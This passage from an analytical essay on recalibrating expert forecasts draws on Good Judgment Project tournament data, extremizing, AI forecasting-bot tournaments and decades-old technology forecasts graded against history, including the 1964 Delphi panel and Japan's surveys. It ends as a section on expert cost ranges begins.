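Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's tournament in each of its four years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The project began the first year with 2,246 volunteers and the second with 1,648, most of them returning. They forecast the answers to 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update their answers until a question closed.

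The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not and to work alone or in teams. They put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams for the second year. Their Brier score runs from 0 to 2, twice the usual scale, so always answering 50% on a yes/no question scores 0.5. The table gives second-year results for questions open for at least a month.

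| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. The role of teams and training is disputed. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the data with a model of each person's underlying ability and reached a different interpretation from the original.

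The project first pooled forecasts using means and medians. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later review by Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), reports that the project then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and finally extremized the result. In the review's example, extremizing moves a pooled forecast from 70% to 90%, which takes an exponent of about 2.6.

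Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested extremizing on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Their formula has one parameter, an exponent, and it beat several widely used ways of pooling forecasts. However, the data did not determine the exponent's best value precisely. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives a range of 1.16 to 3.92, which would turn a pooled forecast of 70% into anything from 73% to 97%.

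It is also unclear how much extremizing contributed to the project's victories. INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Crowd Wiser* calls it one of the main reasons the project outperformed the other university teams by 30–70%. But that margin also includes the effects of better forecasters, training, teamwork and weighting.

### A shift that looked like extremizing

The clearest figures for a transform's gain come from Turner and colleagues, a different group in the same tournament, whose comparison Han and Budescu single out. It used 176 resolved yes/no questions and 1,401 participants. Turner and colleagues fitted the two-parameter log-odds transform to 90% of the questions, scored it on the remaining 10%, and repeated this with different splits until every question had been used for testing. The Brier scores here use the usual 0-to-1 scale.

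| Method | Brier score | Gain over the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.153 | – |
| Average, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| The same, with a separate curve for each person | 0.110 | 28.2% |

Fitting a separate correction curve to each person gave the best average score, but a single shared curve did better on 131 of the 176 questions. The personal curves' small lead came from large gains on a few questions. Most participants had answered too few questions to reveal a stable individual bias.

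With a shared curve and averaged log odds, the fitted exponent was only 1.16. The other parameter, δ, was 0.50, which halves the odds of every forecast. Together, the two parameters lower a forecast of 50% to 33% and one of 90% to 86%. The main correction was therefore a downward shift. All the questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, most of the events did not happen, and the participants had overestimated the probability of change.

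This raises a doubt about extremizing around 50%. When most events in a set fail to happen and most forecasts are already below 50%, pushing forecasts away from 50% mainly lowers them. An exponent of 2 and the shift-dominated curve just described both turn 30% into 16%, but the exponent raises 70% to 84%, while the curve lowers it to 57%. An analyst who fits only an exponent may therefore credit extremizing with a gain that comes from correcting optimism, and will then raise high forecasts that should be lowered.

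The comparison doesn't show that the Good Judgment Project made this mistake. Its forecasters were different people, and averaging log odds already provides some of the extremizing that an average of probabilities needs. But technology questions usually have the same form, with a deadline and a status quo that persists if nothing happens. Anyone who uses an exponent from a tournament should fit the shift alongside it.

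### Why some groups need no extremizing

The best exponent also depended on who was forecasting. Mellers and colleagues report in their review that pools of many independent forecasters were most accurate after heavy extremizing, while ordinary teams of about 15 needed less and teams of superforecasters needed none. The superforecasters had gathered a lot of information and shared it so thoroughly that each member's forecast already reflected what the others knew.

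Differences in random error work in the same direction. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and three judges miss that figure by −2, 0 and +2 on the log-odds scale. Their probabilities average 89%, and an exponent of 1.42 brings the average back to 95%. If the errors are only a quarter as large, as they might be for experts, the average is 94.6% and the exponent is 1.03. This fits Baron and colleagues' finding that expert groups need less extremizing. The median is 95% in both cases, and Han and Budescu report that medians needed smaller exponents than means in the same data, from the Good Judgment Project.

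In some cases the best exponent in the project's data was below 1, which moves the pooled forecast towards 50%. This is expected when group members share information and are also overconfident, as may be true of technology specialists who attend the same conferences. The project chose superforecasters for their accuracy on resolved questions, whereas survey organisers usually choose specialists for their publications or positions. A panel of specialists can therefore share as much information as the superforecasters did without being as well calibrated, and then even an exponent of 1 is too high.

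Mellers and colleagues also warn against extremizing forecasts of war deaths, pandemics and other outcomes dominated by rare, enormous events. The historical record for these can look calm for decades, so a low pooled probability may reflect only the absence of a recent disaster. Extremizing it from 5% to 1% would remove most of the forecast's remaining allowance for a disaster.

### Bias, information and noise

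A forecaster can become more accurate by correcting a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, by learning more, or by being less erratic. The bias-information-noise model separates these three improvements. Like the particle model of overlapping evidence, it assumes that an event happens if the total of the evidence for and against it is positive. Bias is a constant error in a forecaster's impression of that total, information is how closely the impression tracks the true total, and noise is variation in the impression that is unrelated to the true total. For example, a forecaster who says 40% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday without learning anything new is noisy.

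In the model, lower noise accounted for more than half of the improvement from training, from teamwork and from elite teams of superforecasters. The rest of the superforecasters' advantage over ordinary teams came from lower bias and better information. The researchers had expected training to work mainly by reducing bias, and elite teams to help by finding more information as well as by reducing bias and noise.

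*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model to assess methods of pooling forecasts. Simple averaging improved on a typical individual forecast almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes, also reduced bias and added information.

Averaging reduces noise, a shift corrects bias, and extremizing recovers information scattered among forecasters. If noise is the largest problem, most of the achievable gain comes from pooling, before any transform. For an analyst with a panel of twenty, avoiding a bad pooling rule matters more than fine-tuning the extremizing exponent.

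The model has no separate category for total misses. Suppose a panel reads the evidence well on nineteen questions but relies on a false report on the twentieth. The model has to treat that failure as some combination of extra noise, weaker information and, if such failures tend to point the same way, bias. Its success in explaining the tournament is therefore not evidence against a mixture model, though it does suggest that ordinary noise was a much bigger part of the error on questions lasting about three months.

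### When last year's exponent fails

If expert errors are regular, a correction fitted to old forecasts should improve new ones. Han and Budescu tested this on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, with data from 2001 to 2017. They first compared ways of choosing the exponent once the outcomes were known. Using one exponent per indicator for all quarters and horizons lowered the average Brier score only slightly, from 0.217 to 0.200 for inflation and from 0.219 to 0.204 for unemployment, and did not improve it for growth. Fitting a new exponent to the panel's average distribution for every quarter and horizon lowered the inflation score much further, to 0.092.

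Nearly all of the gain came from exponents that were each fitted to one quarter's outcome, which nobody can know in advance. If the forecasters had one stable bias, a single exponent would have captured most of the gain.

Their practical test used only exponents that would have been available at the time. For each new set of forecasts, they took the exponent from the most recent set that had come due at the same horizon. The table shows the average Brier score, in a version for ordered bins, before and after this correction.

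| Horizon | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

For the current year, the correction cut the score by about a third and improved 79% of individual forecasts. For later years, it made forecasts worse in eight of nine cases and raised the score by almost half for growth two years later. Han and Budescu also tried the median of the individual forecasters' exponents, which did worse than the panel-wide exponent in eleven of the twelve combinations.

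A likely reason is that everyone in a quarterly survey forecasts the same number. Fifty forecasts of growth in 2009 share one outcome, so an exponent fitted to them reflects what happened that year. If the economy surprised the whole panel, the exponent is fitted to that surprise and then used to correct the next set of forecasts. Fitting it to several years of outcomes would have made it steadier, but the weak results for a single overall exponent suggest that this wouldn't have helped much.

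For unemployment forecasts five or six years ahead, the median best exponent was 0, leaving aside exponents above 10. Han and Budescu's transform works on cumulative probabilities, so an exponent of 0 moves almost all the probability into the highest bin that the forecaster considered possible, rather than discarding the forecast. This scores best when unemployment ends up near or above the top of her range. Euro-area unemployment rose from under 8% in 2008 to about 12% in 2013, after the financial crisis, and five-year forecasts made before the crisis could hardly have allowed for that. The odd exponent seems to result from an error the forecasters shared, which the one-parameter transform had no way to represent.

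### Forecasts over 25 years

Tournaments rarely cover horizons of five years or more, which are common in technology forecasting. The main exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions concerned nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders. Both are rare enough in any given year that long-range forecasters have a reasonable chance of doing well.

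Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast horizon lengthened on borders, where expertise gave no advantage at short range. The right correction for a ten-year forecast may therefore depend more on the topic than on the horizon. An analyst with only short-range results could use them as a rough guide to which long-range forecasts to trust.

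The researchers then asked how the scores would change if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then. With so few independent events, a single different outcome can reverse a conclusion about who forecasts better, and it would change a fitted miss rate at least as much.

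Outcomes over long horizons are also correlated. An expert who assumed in 1988 that the Soviet Union would survive would have been wrong about the borders of more than a dozen future countries. Scoring each border separately would count that one false assumption as a dozen errors. A recalibration curve fitted to those scores would imply that the expert was badly overconfident about borders in general, even though most of the errors came from one belief.

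### Tournaments for AI forecasters

Many AI systems now forecast the same kinds of events, which makes them convenient for testing pooling. Metaculus runs a tournament three times a year in which developers enter bots, programs that use language models to research questions and give probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A pool of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against the professionals, where 0 is a tie, and the difference was well within the range of chance. A pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

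On a yes/no question, a point is a hundredth of a unit of log score, so a 12-point deficit is like always giving the actual outcome 89% of the probability that the professionals gave it. The larger pool lost most of the improvement that the best bots had made since 2025, when a pool of leading bots trailed by about 20 points.

In spring 2026, Metaculus tested pools of many sizes, drawn from 173 bots, on 99 questions that the professionals also answered. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Pools of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no reliable difference between sizes. Accuracy fell once the pool grew past ten and levelled off at about fifty bots. Metaculus chose the members by their results on other questions, so the selection did not rely on hindsight.

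For yes/no questions, these pools used the median, which limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts but doesn't help when most forecasts are mediocre. Sixty-five of the spring bots were Metaculus's own and ran different models on the same prompt, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independently designed systems. Extremizing the full pool as if it contained 173 separate opinions would be hard to justify. Selecting good forecasters first appears to matter more than the transform applied afterwards, but it requires resolved questions on which to judge them.

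The spring results also show how a few questions can decide a contest under the log score. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions but finished only 1.25 points ahead, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A correction could therefore look very different depending on whether it is judged by how often it helps or by its average score. A mixture lowers the score slightly on most questions and raises it a lot on a few, so it will tend to look bad when judged by how often it helps, even when it is the right correction.

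Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that most winning bot makers average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities. A cap affects near-certain forecasts in the same way as the ceiling of a mixture, but leaves moderate forecasts unchanged. A mixture with a miss rate of 4.3% and a base rate of 30% has a ceiling of 97%, the same as a cap at that level. The survey doesn't show how much each step adds, since the same developers probably also have better search tools and newer models.

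Alur and colleagues' *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes another system that recalibrates its forecasts to counter biases in language models' probabilities. The system matched superforecasters on the ForecastBench forecasting benchmark, with help from news search and a supervising model that reconciled conflicting forecasts. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put leading models in general at about that level. Bots can answer thousands of questions, so their developers can estimate a recalibration curve far more precisely than anyone could for a human panel. But the curve may need refitting for each new model, because its biases may differ from its predecessor's.

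### What a short horizon hides

Tournaments favour fitted transforms because they produce many outcomes quickly, while the same forecasters are still answering the same kinds of questions. Even so, the estimates are imprecise. In the comparison with 176 questions, recalibrating the average produced a gain of 21.9%, with a 95% interval from 8.8% to 35.4%. With 38 questions and the same variability, the interval would be about twice as wide and would include zero.

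For technology forecasts, the wait for outcomes is the greater obstacle. Fitting an exponent for ten-year forecasts requires forecasts made at least ten years ago, and the panel, the field and the methods may all have changed since then. Using an exponent fitted to three-month questions assumes that experts make the same errors at both horizons, and the central bank survey gives little support for that.

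Short questions also leave little time for total misses. A government rarely changes its whole direction in 102 days, and if it does, forecasters can update before the question closes. Once a planner has acted on a forecast of commercial fusion in fifteen years, it is too late for such an update, and the approach behind the forecast has fifteen years to fail. A miss rate estimated from tournament questions is therefore probably too low for technology forecasts. The Brier score also limits the penalty for a confident failure, so an exponent chosen to minimize that score can be too high for anyone who would suffer badly from being confidently wrong.

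## Evidence from old technology forecasts checked against history

Forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s are decades old, unlike tournament questions, so most events that were merely late should have happened by now, while many of the total misses should still not have happened. Researchers have graded several large collections of old forecasts, but few of the forecasters gave probabilities, and the results depend heavily on the grading rule.

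### Right to within 30%

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast made in 1990, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38–39% for forecasts looking up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

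Fye and colleagues found that experts were the most likely to name events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, best predicted the dates. Events were as likely to come sooner than forecast as later, so shifting every forecast date by the same amount would not have helped.

The study covered 310 verified forecasts, and a 2012 extension raised the total to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Even with the larger sample, the researchers could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

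The grant-maker Open Philanthropy then commissioned the same group to study longer-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. All were for at least ten years ahead, and they covered populations and economies as well as technologies. The table leaves out two methods with very few forecasts, along with 12 forecasts that Mullins excluded as outliers.

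| Method | Forecasts | Within 30% of the horizon | Happened at any time | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 6 years early |
| Scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 0 |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 0 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 0 |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 1.75 years late |

"Early" here means that the event came before its forecast date. No method had a large median error in the late direction, the error that multiplying horizons is meant to fix.

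The experts did worst in both percentage columns, which reverses the earlier finding that they are good at judging whether something will happen. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report, so the table compares documents as much as methods.

Mullins found no decline in accuracy beyond ten years. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. But the 30% rule allows much larger errors in long forecasts, with three years either side for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. Mullins calculated that a guess spread evenly over 59 years would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as such a guess, while the longest ones probably did only a little better.

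The guess would succeed 21% of the time across all horizons. Mullins tested whether any method was significantly worse than this, found that none was, and concluded that all of them were better. That doesn't follow, because the experts' 17% is lower than the guess's 21%, though not significantly.

The 12 outliers, which are errors of more than 23 years, matter more here than they did to Mullins because total misses should show up among them. Three of the events happened much later than forecast and nine happened much earlier. Five of those nine had already happened by the time of the forecast. One forecast from 1964, for example, gave 1984 as the date of something that Mullins's team dated to 1942. The forecasters presumably meant something more demanding than what the graders found, so these five errors are weak evidence about how experts judge time.

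### The 1964 panel after 54 years

Restoring the three outliers gives 61 expert forecasts, apparently all but one from Gordon and Helmer's panel. They are a good test of the two corrections because more than half a century had passed by the time Mullins's team finished checking them.

By 2018, 39 of the 61 events (64%) had not happened. Of the 22 that had, at least 12 happened six or more years before the forecast date. One happened 25 years after it, and none of the others was more than ten years late.

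This comparison of corrections assumes that every forecast gave the event a 50% chance of happening by 1984, twenty years ahead. It also assumes that the uncertainty followed the log-logistic distribution used earlier for this panel, with the 90% date 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. Without correction, these forecasts imply that only one or two of the 61 events would still not have happened after 54 years.

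The table shows what three corrections imply when fitted to the record. The first multiplies every horizon by 3.1, the factor needed to leave 39 events outstanding. The second also lets the spread change. The third is a mixture in which 64% of the events never happen and the rest keep the original spread, with their horizons multiplied by 0.67.

| Outcome by 2018 | Actual | Multiplier | Multiplier and wider spread | Mixture with "never" |
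|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more years early | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Between that and ten years late | 9 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| More than ten years late | 1 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Not yet happened | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |

Multiplying forecast times by a constant fits the record badly. A factor large enough to account for the events that have not happened implies that most of the others should have come decades late, and hardly any did. A smaller factor would fit the events that happened but would leave far too few still to happen.

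Widening the spread improves the fit but produces strange forecasts. The 50% date moves to 136 years after the forecast, and the 90% date to about 4,800 years. The mixture also uses two fitted numbers, but it makes the four counts about thirty times as probable as the wide-spread version does. This is fairly good evidence for a separate group of failures, though it depends on the near-absence of late arrivals, a difference of about four events.

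The corrections also give different forecasts for the 39 outstanding events. The multiplier implies that about 17 will happen between 2018 and 2038, the wide spread implies three, and the mixture implies none.

Several features of the data make the comparison less secure than the table suggests. At least 15 of the forecasts looked 36 years ahead instead of 20. That left less time for events to arrive late, which weakens the case against the wide spread. But even if all 61 forecasts had looked 36 years ahead, the multiplier would still imply too few early events, with fewer than four arriving six or more years early.

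The early arrivals are suspect too. The panel forecast that general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, and Mullins notes that vaccines against individual diseases had existed since the early 1900s. If the graders matched several forecasts to easier achievements than the panel meant, the 0.67 multiplier reflects the grading. It would be a mistake to use it to shorten forecast horizons by a third. The multiplier also fails when the 12 early events are excluded. Refitted to the other 49, it implies that eight or nine of the ten arrivals should have been more than ten years late, but only one was.

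One of the study's rules probably inflates the "never" group. When a forecast said that a condition would still hold in a given year and it did not, the team didn't check whether it held again later. Some events that had not happened by the time of the check may also just be late. In a different document, NASA forecast in 1975 that the United States would develop reusable, vertical-landing heavy rockets for cheap access to orbit by 2000. Mullins's team noted that such a rocket existed by 2018, but recorded the forecast as unrealized because nobody had yet shown that the rocket was cheap. An analyst who repeated the check a few years later might well move the forecast from "never" to "late".

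The same NASA report made two forecasts that failed for the same reason, so one mistake can count twice. It forecast that imaging instruments on Earth satellites would be capable of returning at least 10 trillion bits a day by 2000, and separately that at least one satellite would return that much.

### Japan's outstanding third

Japan has surveyed experts about future technologies roughly every five years since 1971, and has used later surveys to check the earlier ones. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers in between. The first survey covered 644 topics and the fifth covered 1,149, so the record is much larger than that of the 1964 panel.

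The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research organization, charted the results in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The shares below are as of about twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
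| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

After twenty years, 29% of the topics had not happened (an average weighted by the number of topics). We can't tell from this figure alone which events are late and which will never happen, because the surveys looked thirty years ahead and some topics were not due yet.

The later check, in 2009–10, is more informative. Expert panels reassessed all five surveys, the oldest of which was almost forty years old. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of topics were fully or partly realized. Over time, more topics moved from partly to fully realized, but the remaining 30% did not shrink. Yokoo concludes that these topics could not be realized within a few decades or had become obsolete.

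If the missing topics were only late, the group should have shrunk a lot. With the spread of the 1964 panel, a set of events that is 71% complete after 20 years would be 97% complete after 39. A much wider spread would make the group shrink more slowly, and a plateau can be temporary, as with the simulated patients in the cure-model studies. Still, a group that stays at about 30% in so large a record is the best evidence in these studies for a "never" component.

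The 30% failure rate may be too low, because in four of the five surveys more than half of the topics were only partly realized after twenty years. A topic counted as partly realized if some of its contents had come about or if it had been realized from some points of view. An investor who needed the whole technology would count many of these as failures. In the 1992 survey, only 10% of topics were fully realized after about twenty years, so the failure rate is 32% if partly realized topics count as successes and 90% if they count as failures.

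The follow-up of the first survey also appears to have had a selection problem. NISTEP, the Japanese science-policy institute that ran the follow-up, assessed 530 of the 644 topics. It chose those forecast to happen before 1991, along with topics forecast for later that had already happened. Adding later topics only when they succeeded raises the success rate.

The more recent *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), also by the Institute for Future Engineering, describes a review of topics from the 1990s surveys. The reviewers first judged every topic, then searched public sources for evidence on those they had judged fully or partly realized. This creates a different asymmetry, because the search can correct topics wrongly judged realized but is less likely to find realized topics that the first judgement missed.

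The 2009–10 panels did not compare forecast years with actual years, because they often found it hard to say when something had been realized. We therefore can't tell from the surveys whether Japanese experts' forecast dates were usually too early or too late, and there were errors in both directions on individual topics. In 1997, experts forecast that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way, in February 1997, just after the experts had answered.

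By contrast, each survey forecast that preventing cancer from spreading was roughly 15 to 20 years away, and each later survey moved the date back. The 1992 panel expected practical treatments in 2007. Multiplying its horizon by 1.5 would have given 2014 or 2015, but the 2009–10 survey forecast a method in 2023 and general clinical use in 2032. A shift fitted to past delays would have had to grow with each survey, and the record doesn't show whether the advance would come late or never.

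The reasons the panels gave for failure are more useful. Technical problems were the most common, and they accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine. Cost was also a major obstacle in transport, energy and space. For around 30% of the unrealized topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys, the panels cited an alternative technology, most often in computing and communications. One such topic was a worldwide automatic network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, which the experts expected in 2004. By then people were using the internet instead. The experts were right that people would want worldwide digital communication, but the forecast was a total miss about the method because the ISDN network would not have arrived even with more time.

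### Misses cluster by field

The share of forecast events that failed to happen is much larger in some fields than in others. The best-known example comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of technologists and futurists to grade the list. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

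*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes the grading. Eight judges rated each forecast from 1 to 5, and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the hundred forecasts met that standard. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives and cheap ballistic missile defence were among the worst-rated.

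Albright's scale has separate ratings for "not yet" (3), "just wrong" (4) and forecasts so odd that the judges wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking (5). These ratings come close to separating late hits from total misses, but averaging them across judges obscures the difference. If four judges rate a forecast 2 and four rate it 4, the average is 3, or "not yet", although no judge chose that rating.

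Kott and Perconti found a similar divide among 81 military forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, allowing partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing, communication and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

Albright's suggested explanation is that computers and communication equipment had already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Hibernation had no comparable trend. An analyst can check for such a trend in advance, so its presence or absence could help set the miss rate.

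The clustering does not prove there are two kinds of forecast. The seven category averages in the military study were 0.50, 0.66, 0.67, 0.75, 0.81, 0.94 and 0.95, with no clear gap between good and bad ones. A separate recalibration curve for each field would describe them about as well as two kinds of forecast would. Under either model, a correction fitted to computing forecasts should not be applied to energy or medicine. An analyst who pools all fields will correct the computing forecasts too much and the rest too little.

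Demand and policy also affect which forecasts fail. The economist John Kay points out that the automated grocery store, an item from Kahn and Wiener's era, is technically feasible but people don't want it. In the Japanese surveys, the disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste missed its forecast date of 2009 because of what the panel called a social problem. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans had predicted the effects of technologies significantly less well than the technologies themselves.

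Kott and Perconti deliberately left demand out of their grading because they reasoned that armies often adopt a weapon only when a war requires it, which depends on politics. They counted a technology if someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or put one into even experimental use. This choice helps explain why their score of 0.76 is so much higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons.

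Another difference is that Kott and Perconti counted technologies that arrived far ahead of schedule as successes, while under the 30% rule they were failures. This does not explain the whole gap, because at most 20 of the 61 forecasts from 1964 would have passed even if they had needed only to come true by their forecast dates.

An analyst should therefore use a miss rate for the same kind of event as the one being forecast. Experts may correctly predict that a laboratory will demonstrate a technology but wrongly predict that it will sell, so a miss rate taken from the military study would be too low for a sales forecast.

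### What the graders add

The same forecasts, checked against the same facts, can score very differently depending on the grader's choices. Kott and Perconti report that their 81 statements scored 0.76 on average, that 81% were at least half right, and that 89% pointed to a line of research that had made significant advances and was still attracting funding. By the last standard, the 1964 panel's forecast of fusion power by 1986 would probably count as correct.

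Scores for individual futurists vary even more. The futurist Andy Hines reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were exactly right and only 3% wrong. The blogger Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. The two may have graded different predictions, but Luu also accuses Kurzweil of exaggerating the facts in his own favour. Anyone fitting a correction to Kurzweil's forecasts would first have to decide whose grades to believe.

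Grading errors are especially awkward because they look like total misses. Suppose graders get a share g of outcomes wrong, as often in one direction as in the other. Events with a true probability p will then appear to happen with frequency

(1 − 2g) × p + g

Grading errors produce the same straight line as a mixture with a miss rate of 2g and a base rate of 50%, where g is the share of outcomes that graders misjudge. If g is 5%, perfectly calibrated forecasts will seem to have a miss rate of 10%. Collecting more forecasts won't remove this effect, but having two people grade the same forecasts independently gives some idea of its size.

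Judges disagree about whether old forecasts came true mainly because the forecasts are vaguely worded. Muehlhauser notes that Albright's judges differed greatly in how many of the hundred forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Researchers usually deal with vague forecasts by dropping the vaguest ones, but this changes the sample. Kott and Perconti removed forecasts too broad to judge, and Mullins's team could verify only 57% of the usable forecasts it had collected. If evidence that something happened is easier to find than evidence that it didn't, the remaining forecasts will look more accurate than the full set. Mullins's team also wrote a dictionary for the statements it kept, defining "a few" years as three and "significant" growth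 as more than 15%. This makes the grading consistent, though the original forecasters never agreed to those definitions.

Fame also affects which forecasts get checked, because people remember predictions partly for having come true. In 2014, newspapers widely praised predictions that Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier. Kott and Perconti call these assessments anecdotal and knew of no quantitative one. Their own sources include a 1991 adventure novel whose accuracy they describe as uncanny, and a novel whose weapons had all proved impossible would have been less likely to attract attention. Kahn and Wiener's book became famous before anyone could know how accurate it was, so its 45% is less open to this objection. But it is one book by one institute, and its hundred forecasts share many assumptions.

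These problems made Open Philanthropy cautious about the whole literature. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that the studies by Fye, Albright, and Kott and Perconti all have many of the same limitations. Open Philanthropy also found the follow-up it had commissioned from Mullins hard to learn from.

### The missing probabilities

The biggest obstacle to using this evidence to choose between corrections is that most old forecasts give no probability, only a date or a statement that something will happen. Graders also often discarded what little the forecasters had said about their confidence. A 36% failure rate would show serious overconfidence if the experts had said they were 95% sure, but it is exactly what we should expect if they had said 64%.

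Kott and Perconti turned statements such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" into plain predictions that the technology would exist. Some of the forecasts they graded contradicted each other. One source predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020, while others predicted that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy another aircraft. At least one of these had to be wrong, however well calibrated the forecasters were. Under Mullins's rules, a probability of 60% or more counted as a prediction that the event would happen, and 40% or less as a prediction that it would not. An expert who says 65% and is right 65% of the time would therefore appear to be wrong on about a third of her forecasts.

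Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to stating a probability. They wrote that for each of their hundred innovations, a responsible person could argue that success before 2000 was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser thinks this could mean either that they expected 90–95% of the list to come true, or that they gave 90–95% of the items a good chance each, perhaps 65–90%. He prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, and Kahn and Wiener's rough betting odds for those imply probabilities of up to 83%. The main hundred should therefore have been above 83%.

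On that reading, a stated probability of about 92% corresponds to a success rate of 45%. A pure shift in log odds can reproduce this by dividing the odds by 14. A mixture can also reproduce it, with a miss rate of 51% if missed innovations never happen, or 76% if they happen 30% of the time. With only one stated probability, the overall success rate can't distinguish between the two corrections.

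If missed innovations never happen, the miss rate is about 13% for computers and communication and more than 46% in every other field. If Kahn and Wiener meant a probability of only 65%, their computing forecasts were too cautious, since 80% came true, but the other fields' results would still imply a miss rate of at least 23%. Under that reading, no single shift could have corrected both groups, because the computing forecasts needed to go up and the others needed to come down.

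## Evidence from expert ranges for technology costs and performance

Few of the old forecasts came with a probability, but surveys about future costs usually ask for a range with a stated probability. Once the true costs are known, an analyst can calculate their outcome percentiles and see both how many ranges missed and how large the misses were. However, few of these ranges have reached their target dates, and many of those that have are for a handful of energy technologies whose costs tend to move together.

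### From three numbers to a coverage figure

Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, asked 140 specialists about the levelized cost of wind energy, which is the price per megawatt-hour a project must earn to cover all its costs. For each future year, an expert gave a low cost with a 10% chance that the typical project would be cheaper, a high cost with a 10% chance that it would be more expensive, and a middle cost that was equally likely to be too high or too low. The low and high costs bound an 80% range.

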